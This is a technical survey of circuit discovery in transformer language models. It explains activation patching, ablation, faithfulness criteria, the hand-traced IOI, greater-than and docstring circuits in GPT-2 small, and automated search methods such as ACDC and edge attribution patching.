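# Circuit discovery in transformers and what behavioural search can show about mechanisms

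## What a circuit is and how interventions measure it

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers believe is responsible for one of the network's behaviours, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. The study of circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's outputs by breaking down its internal computation. Researchers mainly study circuits through intervention, which means changing some of the numbers inside a running model and measuring how the output changes. Much of this work is on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

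Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Zoom In*. Inspired by neuroscience and cell biology, they examined single neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They argued that such a network consists of features, which are directions in a layer's activations that respond to something recognisable, like a curve or a dog's head, and that the weights between features form circuits. They could read an algorithm off some of these circuits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this work to very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) then traced a circuit for a natural-language task in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their nodes were whole components of the model instead of features, so "circuit" came to mean a coarser description of a network than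 it had in 2020.

Researchers still define circuits differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph that can serve as a description of a mechanism, the organisation of parts and transformations that produces a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. A subgraph can meet the operational definition without explaining how the intact model works, and much of the dispute over circuits is about this difference.

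### The transformer as a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a number called a logit, which measures how strongly the model favours that token as the next one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Between input and logits, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds an update to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. Two kinds of component supply the updates. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector at the receiving position with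 key vectors at that position and the earlier ones to get a set of weights, mixes the value vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to L,

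where h_0 is the embedding and each Attn_k is itself the sum of that layer's heads.

Because the updates add up, the output of an early head stays available to every later component unless something cancels it. A graph of the model therefore has an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads and one MLP layer in each of its 12 layers, which makes 158 nodes with the embedding and the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of edges at about 32,000. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately reproduces this figure, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output, or 32,491 in all. Any subset of these edges is a candidate circuit, so there are too many candidates to test them all.

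The analyst chooses how detailed the graph is. In a coarser graph, each head has a single input. A finer graph can have a separate copy of each node for every token position, or split the MLP layers into neurons.

### A task, a corrupted prompt and a score

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

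To find the parts that matter, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that changes only the deciding fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped the repeated name to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The new sentence is just as natural and the same length, but the answer is now "John".

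An experiment on such a pair traces only what differs between the two prompts. Components that register that a name should come next receive the same information in both, so the experiment does not detect them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of the IOI sentence and the property each one isolates. For the prompt above, whose names appear in the order Mary, John, John, the corruptions are as follows.

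| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Everything in the task that depends on the names |

A behaviour score then reduces the model's output to one number. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference:

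LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

The ratio of the two probabilities is e to the power LD, so a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time. The main alternative, KL divergence, compares whole distributions. With P for the intact model's probabilities and Q for those of the altered model,

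D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t.

It is zero only if the two agree on every token.

The choice of score can change the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference, because components contribute to it roughly additively, as they do to the residual stream, and because a component that raises both names equally leaves it unchanged. Probabilities distort the size of an effect, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy doesn't change until an answer crosses a threshold, so it hides components that each contribute a little. Some heads in GPT-2 small push against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can score a higher logit difference than the full model. KL divergence counts this departure from the full model as an error, but it also counts changes that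 have nothing to do with the two names.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. In its most common form it takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the behaviour score.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value, let all later components recompute, and record the score.

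Zhang and Nanda normalise the result so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted prompt, where the model now favours "John". Patching one head raises the difference from −2 to 2, which recovers (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 80% of the gap between the two prompts. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows where the deciding information passes.

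The head's stored activation already contains whatever earlier components contributed to it, so the 80% recovery doesn't measure the head's contribution alone. Several heads along one chain can each restore most of the behaviour, and their recoveries need not add up to 100%. A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model. If the damaged model favoured neither name, the score would rise from −2 to 0, which would register as 40% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. Barez and colleagues note that the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patched score can be higher than the clean one or lower than the corrupted one, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close together.

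Patching a head's output changes the input to every downstream component. Researchers test a single edge by substituting the stored value only in the input to one chosen component. Wang and colleagues introduced this variant as path patching.

### Noising, denoising and ablation

The procedure above is called denoising. The experimenter patches clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter patches corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same component. The head that recovers 80% in the example might, when noised, lower the clean score only from 3 to 1, which is 40% of the 5-point gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

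Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising identifies both. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore the completion while the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean activation already holds the combined result. Denoising therefore tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour at that depth of the network, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. Redundant components make the noising test unreliable, because one can compensate for another.

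Ablation removes a component's information without aiming at one particular contrast. Researchers do this in three ways:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the usual average value; Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over a dataset. It erases what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the very fact that a name occurs twice.
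- Resample ablation substitutes the value from another input, which makes it the same operation as noising with a corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer it on the ground that zeros and averages push the model towards activations that no real input produces.

Unnatural inputs can change an intervention's results considerably. Early studies of factual recall corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda repeated such an experiment in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The peak that had seemed to locate factual recall in certain MLP layers was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they replaced a name. In the IOI task, they found different sets of heads with the two kinds of corruption. They suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal operation, but call their evidence tentative.

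### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching one component at a time produces a list of components that may belong to the circuit. To test a circuit as a whole, researchers keep its parts intact, ablate everything outside it and measure how well the model still performs the task. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference over the task's sentences. Wang and colleagues used these quantities to define three criteria.

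A circuit C is faithful to a model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F is the score on the task. The 26-head IOI circuit scores 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retains 87% of the score. Other papers report the ratio F(C)/F(M), or the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit, where C∖K means the circuit without K. The circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same parts. If removing K breaks the circuit but not the model, the model has other parts that do the same job, and the circuit omits them. Checking every K is infeasible (26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets), so researchers test a sample of them.

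Minimality requires that, for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K of other nodes for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because removing a node that has a substitute changes F little unless the substitute is removed too.

A faithfulness figure depends on how the experimenter ablates and on what counts as outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the edges that the discovery method selected with keeping every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge starts. In Pythia models, the second practice raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Size also matters, since a circuit that recovers 80% of the score with 1% of the components is better than one that recovers 90% with 10%. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient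 at once.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Reports of circuits tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

A component has **influence** on a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Patching a single component establishes this if the effect holds across many prompts and more than one score. It gives little evidence about what happens when other components change too. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) illustrates this with two heads, A feeding B, whose outputs are summarised as numbers a and b. When B is not patched, b = ma + c. Patching A preserves this relation, and patching B leaves a at its clean value a₀, so the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero in both cases. Two accounts of the model that differ by any multiple of this term therefore fit all the single-patch data equally well.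 For five components connected in this way and accounts written as cubic polynomials, single patches leave 71.4% of the dimensions of the polynomial space undetermined.

Trained models are less opaque than this idealised case. In GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches could in principle tell all the cubic accounts apart, but they gave weak evidence. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when both components were patched together. Kadu and colleagues also tested one connection of the IOI circuit directly. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They regard the result as exploratory, but it suggests that, on this connection, the later head's effect measured alone carries over when the earlier head is also changed.

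A subgraph is **sufficient** if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. The evidence for this is its faithfulness when everything else is ablated, preferably compared with that of random subgraphs of the same size. Restoring the behaviour by denoising one late activation does not show sufficiency, because the rest of the model is still running. A set of true influence claims can fall well short of sufficiency. For example, when Zhang and Nanda patched the IOI heads one at a time and scored them by logit difference, every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, but they found only one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output.

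A claim about a component's **role** identifies the variable it carries. The IOI circuit's faithfulness would be 87% whether its early heads passed on the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. Distinguishing the two requires an interchange intervention, which sets a component to its value on a second input that differs in only one variable. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching in activations from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the next heads in the chain. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore carry a position and hardly any information about which name it is.

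An **algorithmic claim** is that the parts compute the behaviour in particular steps. For IOI, the proposed steps are to identify the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Knowing that some heads carry a position does not establish how later heads use it, or whether "remove what occurs twice" describes the whole computation. Establishing this requires intervening on each intermediate variable, singly and in combination, and finding that the output changes as the algorithm predicts every time. Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues describe among the standard checks, replaces activations with those from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour should persist.

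A proposed algorithm also implies how the model should behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the correct name too, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences, while an extra mention of John did not increase errors. The algorithm predicts this drop in accuracy. But taken literally, it leaves no name to output when both are repeated, whereas the model still preferred the correct name about three-quarters of the time.

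## Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They traced a behaviour back from the output, guessed what each component did and tested the guess. Researchers still use these circuits as references for newer methods. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the IOI circuit is the closest researchers have to a known right answer in a real language model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses the IOI circuit's heads to check whether six discovery algorithms find the right components.

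Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the usual workflow. The analyst picks a behaviour and a dataset, decides how fine-grained the graph should be, locates important components by patching, interprets them, and tests the resulting subgraph. The analyst may repeat the last three steps many times.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate a head's own effect on the output from effects that pass through later heads. It measures how one head, the sender, affects chosen receivers, such as the logits or the query inputs of later heads. It takes four passes:

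1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names and store those activations too.
3. Run the IOI sentence again, giving the sender its value from the second pass and holding every other head at its value from the first. Let the MLPs and normalisation recompute, and record what the receivers would now get as input.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, overwrite only the receivers' inputs with the recorded values, and measure the logit difference.

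Holding the other heads fixed blocks all routes through those heads but leaves routes through MLPs open, so a "direct" effect in this study may still pass through an MLP.

Using three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence affects the result. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares this corruption with one that swaps one name for another. With the swap, a standard ranking by patching effect would leave four heads of the published circuit out of the top 26. One of those four heads ranks second with three unrelated names.

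### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on to the early layers. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

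| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after first "John" → first "John" | Copy "John" one position along |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" → word after first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
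| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word → second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word → "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word → "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word → varies | Copy a name when the name movers are missing |

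The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average they give 59% of their attention to the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the weight matrices that determine what a head writes, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

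When they patched the paths from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John". To find out what these heads transmit, they built sentences that kept or inverted the position of the repeated name and, separately, kept, randomised or inverted its identity. After patching the S-inhibition outputs from each set, they could approximate the logit difference as

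LD ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N,

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal. The mean error was 7% of the normal score. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as identity. It also seems to be relative, because a longer opening that kept the two mentions the same distance apart left the score almost unchanged (3.57 compared with 3.56).

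The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced it to the duplicate token and induction heads. Induction heads normally continue a repeated pattern by raising the logit of B after A B … A. Here their output acts as a pointer to an earlier position, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how. They also don't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they didn't check in the weights that the duplicate token heads detect repeats.

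The circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, affected the circuit and the full model about equally. But a greedy search, which removed heads one by one to widen the gap between the two, found sets that left their scores up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's normal score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. For minimality, they found at least one test for each head where removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the model's normal score. Keeping head 8.10 when the other S-inhibition heads were removed raised the score from 0.24 to 1.01, but some heads barely passed, including two backup heads that raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45.

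A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The score of a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup heads among others, differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, though the greedy search found equally large gaps in both circuits. The claim of sufficiency is also conditional, because every MLP was kept running throughout. With all MLPs after the first removed, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1.

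### Backup and negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any name movers, they removed the three they had found, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to write "Mary" into the output. The researchers labelled eight heads as backups because they belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff the paper calls arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John" and one more to the second. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method for finding substitute heads against the same eight, so the method's score depends partly on that cutoff.

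The negative heads were a puzzle because they lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they reduce the model's confidence to limit its loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This suppression reduces the model's errors on text in general. In IOI, however, the name movers predict "Mary", which is correct but has already appeared, so the head suppresses it.

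McDougall and colleagues supported this with evidence from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, predicting the token produces a better match with the token's own key than with any other key. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained. The rest of the effect is unexplained, as is exactly when and how strongly the suppression switches on.

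Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later heads to this effect. Backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes "Mary" from the signal reaching these heads, most of them hardly changed, so what controls them is still unclear. Wang and colleagues had suggested that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this form of compensation probably doesn't depend on it.

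### Greater-than and docstrings

The IOI study treated MLPs as black boxes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines a task that depends mainly on them. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should favour two-digit endings above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%. The corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which makes years that are too early for the original prompt acceptable.

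Hanna and colleagues used path patching to identify the circuit's components, which are seven attention heads and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. The researchers then applied the logit lens, multiplying each component's output by the matrix that produces logits. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the starting year, MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years, and MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. The model still scored 72.7% when everything outside the circuit received corrupted input, but −36.6% when the circuit received it instead.

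They also looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. A neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits up or down, so no single neuron can produce a cutoff that moves with the starting year, but the summed output of the ten most important neurons roughly does. This analysis is more detailed than the IOI one, but it leaves open whether the MLPs compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years.

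Researchers described the docstring circuit in 2023, in a four-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. The model's task is to list a Python function's arguments in its docstring, the text that documents the function, in the same order as in the definition. In the proposed mechanism, one head finds the argument that the docstring has just described, other heads link each argument in the definition to the next one, and two final heads copy the next name. Head 1.4 acts as an induction head in the docstring but attends to preceding tokens in the definition, so a description of its role has to include the position. The full model chose the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. A circuit of eight heads scored 42%, and adding three more heads raised this to 58%.

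### Evidence beyond the behaviour score

In these studies, path patching provides evidence that one part of the model influences another along a specific path, and ablating everything outside the circuit provides evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Hand analysis adds evidence, which neither test provides, about what each component does and what algorithm the circuit implements.

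Attention patterns are the easiest of this evidence to collect, and the weakest. They show where a head could get its information, which suggests what the head does but doesn't show that the model depends on it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a case in a Pythia model where attention patterns were a poor guide to which heads the model depended on. Ablating the heads with a name mover's attention pattern improved IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating the previous token heads reduced it by 82 points. The late heads still matter in combination, since a joint ablation made the model prefer the wrong name.

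Weights give better evidence of a component's role because they apply to inputs outside the dataset. But calculating a role from weights assumes an idealised case, such as a head that attends to one token and nothing else, so the result needs checking on real text. McDougall and colleagues checked head 10.7 on web text. In 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

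Predictions about new inputs can test a circuit's proposed algorithm. Wang and colleagues used their algorithm to construct the prompts that repeat the correct name and mislead GPT-2 small, though they concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover, so the drop in accuracy fits the algorithm but doesn't confirm each step. In a similar test in the greater-than study, Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small mistakenly favours later years after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and that it uses the same circuit as before. After "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32 and relies on other components. Certain wordings therefore trigger the circuit, and the model doesn't use it for every comparison.

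### Limits and later tests

All three studies used templates, which make prompts easy to pair but leave open how well a circuit generalises to other prompts. Hanna and colleagues partly answered this by testing their circuit on new prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on a reworded sentence about years, 88.9% on one about prices, and 67.8% on a bare list of years. Adding one MLP and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3%. The IOI circuit varies even within its own templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits form clusters. In GPT-2 they depend strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia more on the wording.

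Averages over the templates also hide failures. ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran the model on all 9 million sentences that one name order allows and found that it fails for some names, including "Lisa". Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. Under mean ablation, it agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly and on 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so any disturbance could flip them, but the gap remained among prompts with similar margins. They then added 63 heads to the circuit, each at a particular position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.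 Random additions of matched size did less well. The original 26 heads thus account for the model's successes at IOI but leave out much of what makes it fail. The docstring circuit is less robust even on correct answers, where its agreement with the model dropped from 77.1% under mean ablation to 47.2% under resampling.

The models are also small. Wang and colleagues compare GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology, a narrow case that brings out phenomena likely to recur elsewhere. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the main steps of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, where part of it serves as a general routine for copying from a list of options, but the negative head there helps the task by lowering the repeated name's logit. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes heads in three Pythia models that also attend to the repeated name and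 lower its logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small redirect other heads' attention. Adhikari's *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained only on a symbolic version of the task, which it solves perfectly with one layer and two heads. Finding the behaviour in another model is therefore poor evidence that the 26-head mechanism is there too.

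Expecting a neat algorithm may also lead an analyst to find one. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because a short, readable algorithm solves it, which makes it a favourable case. Their best safeguard was to look for removals that would contradict their account, and the greedy search found some. Hanna and colleagues made a similar check. The activations entering the MLPs were arranged in order of the starting year, which suggested how the comparison might work, but removing that arrangement hardly changed performance, so they didn't treat it as the explanation.

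Analysing circuits by hand is slow, but when AI agents do it, it is harder to tell whether a result is new. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the IOI heads and their roles from memory, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of the team was employed. An agent that reports this circuit may therefore be recalling it from training.

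## Automated search with patching, gradients and learned masks

Most of the work in a hand analysis is patching one component or connection after another. Conmy and colleagues automated this step in 2023. The analyst still chooses the task, the behaviour score and the level of detail, and interprets the resulting subgraph. Later methods are faster because they estimate the effect of every connection from gradients, or train a mask that switches connections on and off.

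### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the full graph and removes edges, working back from the output. It needs clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. With G for the full model and H for the graph that remains, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Set H equal to G.
2. Start at the output node and move back through the earlier nodes in turn.
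3. For each edge into the current node, run H on the clean prompts with that edge removed too. A removed edge carries its corrupted value.
4. Remove the edge for good if D_KL(G‖H without the edge) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise keep it.

Each test takes one forward pass over the prompts, so searching GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 passes. The number of passes is proportional to the number of edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

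On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges. Researchers had already found all of these edges by hand, and they included all five component types in the published circuit. The model may also use edges that both ACDC and the manual study missed.

A lower threshold τ keeps more edges, so the resulting circuit is larger. The threshold limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, and small increases can add up. Removing 30,000 edges at τ = 0.01 guarantees only that the final divergence is below 300, which is too loose a bound to be useful, so the analyst has to measure the finished circuit's divergence separately.

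The order of the tests also affects which circuit ACDC finds. Suppose heads A and B both send the answer to the output, and either is enough. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other is still enough, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. In one of their tasks, continuing a repeated name, a different order changed the results.

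"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared search methods using circuits from earlier studies as the right answer. It varied each method's threshold and plotted the share of the reference circuit's edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ACDC had a higher AUC than two older pruning methods adapted for the comparison. ACDC's results also depended on the score used. It did well on the docstring task with the task's own score, but on IOI it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence.

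ACDC missed the negative heads in IOI when it used the logit difference, a score that improves when those heads are removed. When it used KL divergence, it kept them only at very small thresholds. The reference circuits are also uncertain. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in this graph, and Conmy and colleagues think hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit more important ones.

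On Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* page, David Bau values the idea behind ACDC more than the algorithm itself. The idea is that a program can search for circuits and that researchers can evaluate the program against known circuits.

### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. The gradient of the behaviour score with respect to an activation measures the effect of a very small change in that activation. Multiplying this gradient by the full difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates the effect of a patch. One backward pass produces the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every individual patch. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than separate runs for patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt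 in GPT-2 XL.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the approximation to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge with activation e and a behaviour score L,

effect of patching e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. If the edge runs from component u to component v, the estimate is the dot product of the change in u's output and the gradient at v's input. EAP ranks the edges by the size of this estimate, averaged over prompt pairs, and keeps the top k.

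Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits. EAP recovered the published edges better than ACDC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the other. They overstate ACDC's compute when they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes, but ACDC still needs about 32,000 passes, compared with three for EAP.

EAP's success is surprising because the approximation behind it is poor. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. The ranking can still be useful if the important edges come out near the top. Errors in the reference circuits may also hide some of EAP's mistakes.

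Nanda found that the approximation works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses, which the analyst then checks with real patches. For this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the analyst will catch the second error during the check.

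### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient is misleading when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score depends on a single activation a through L = min(a, 1), and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the score is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and EAP's estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. This puts an edge that determines the score at the bottom of the ranking.

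The error depends on where the analyst takes the gradient. Nanda's version patches clean activations into the corrupted run and takes the gradient at the corrupted point, where the gradient is 1. The estimated effect is then (3 − 0) × 1 = 3, but the true effect is 1.

For the same reason, EAP can't use KL divergence as its score. On the clean run, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so all the gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues used task scores such as the logit difference instead.

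*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. With x for the input embeddings, z_u for the output of component u and ∇_v for the gradient at the input of component v, the score of an edge is

(z_u,corrupted − z_u,clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x_corrupted + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corrupted)), summed over k = 1 to m.

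In the example, the gradient is 1 while a is between 0 and 1, and 0 from there to 3. Its average over the whole path is 1/3, which gives the true effect, (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1. The usual setting, m = 5, samples a at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first point has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. That is still far better than 0, and the estimate approaches −1 as m grows.

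The answer in this example is exact only because *a* is the model's input. In a real transformer, EAP-IG mixes the input embeddings and lets all the later activations change together, whereas a patch changes one edge and leaves the rest of the run as it was. Using more steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the estimate will match the true effect. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the internal activations. It needs compute proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers, whereas the original method, also called EAP-IG-inputs, needs compute proportional to the number of steps alone.

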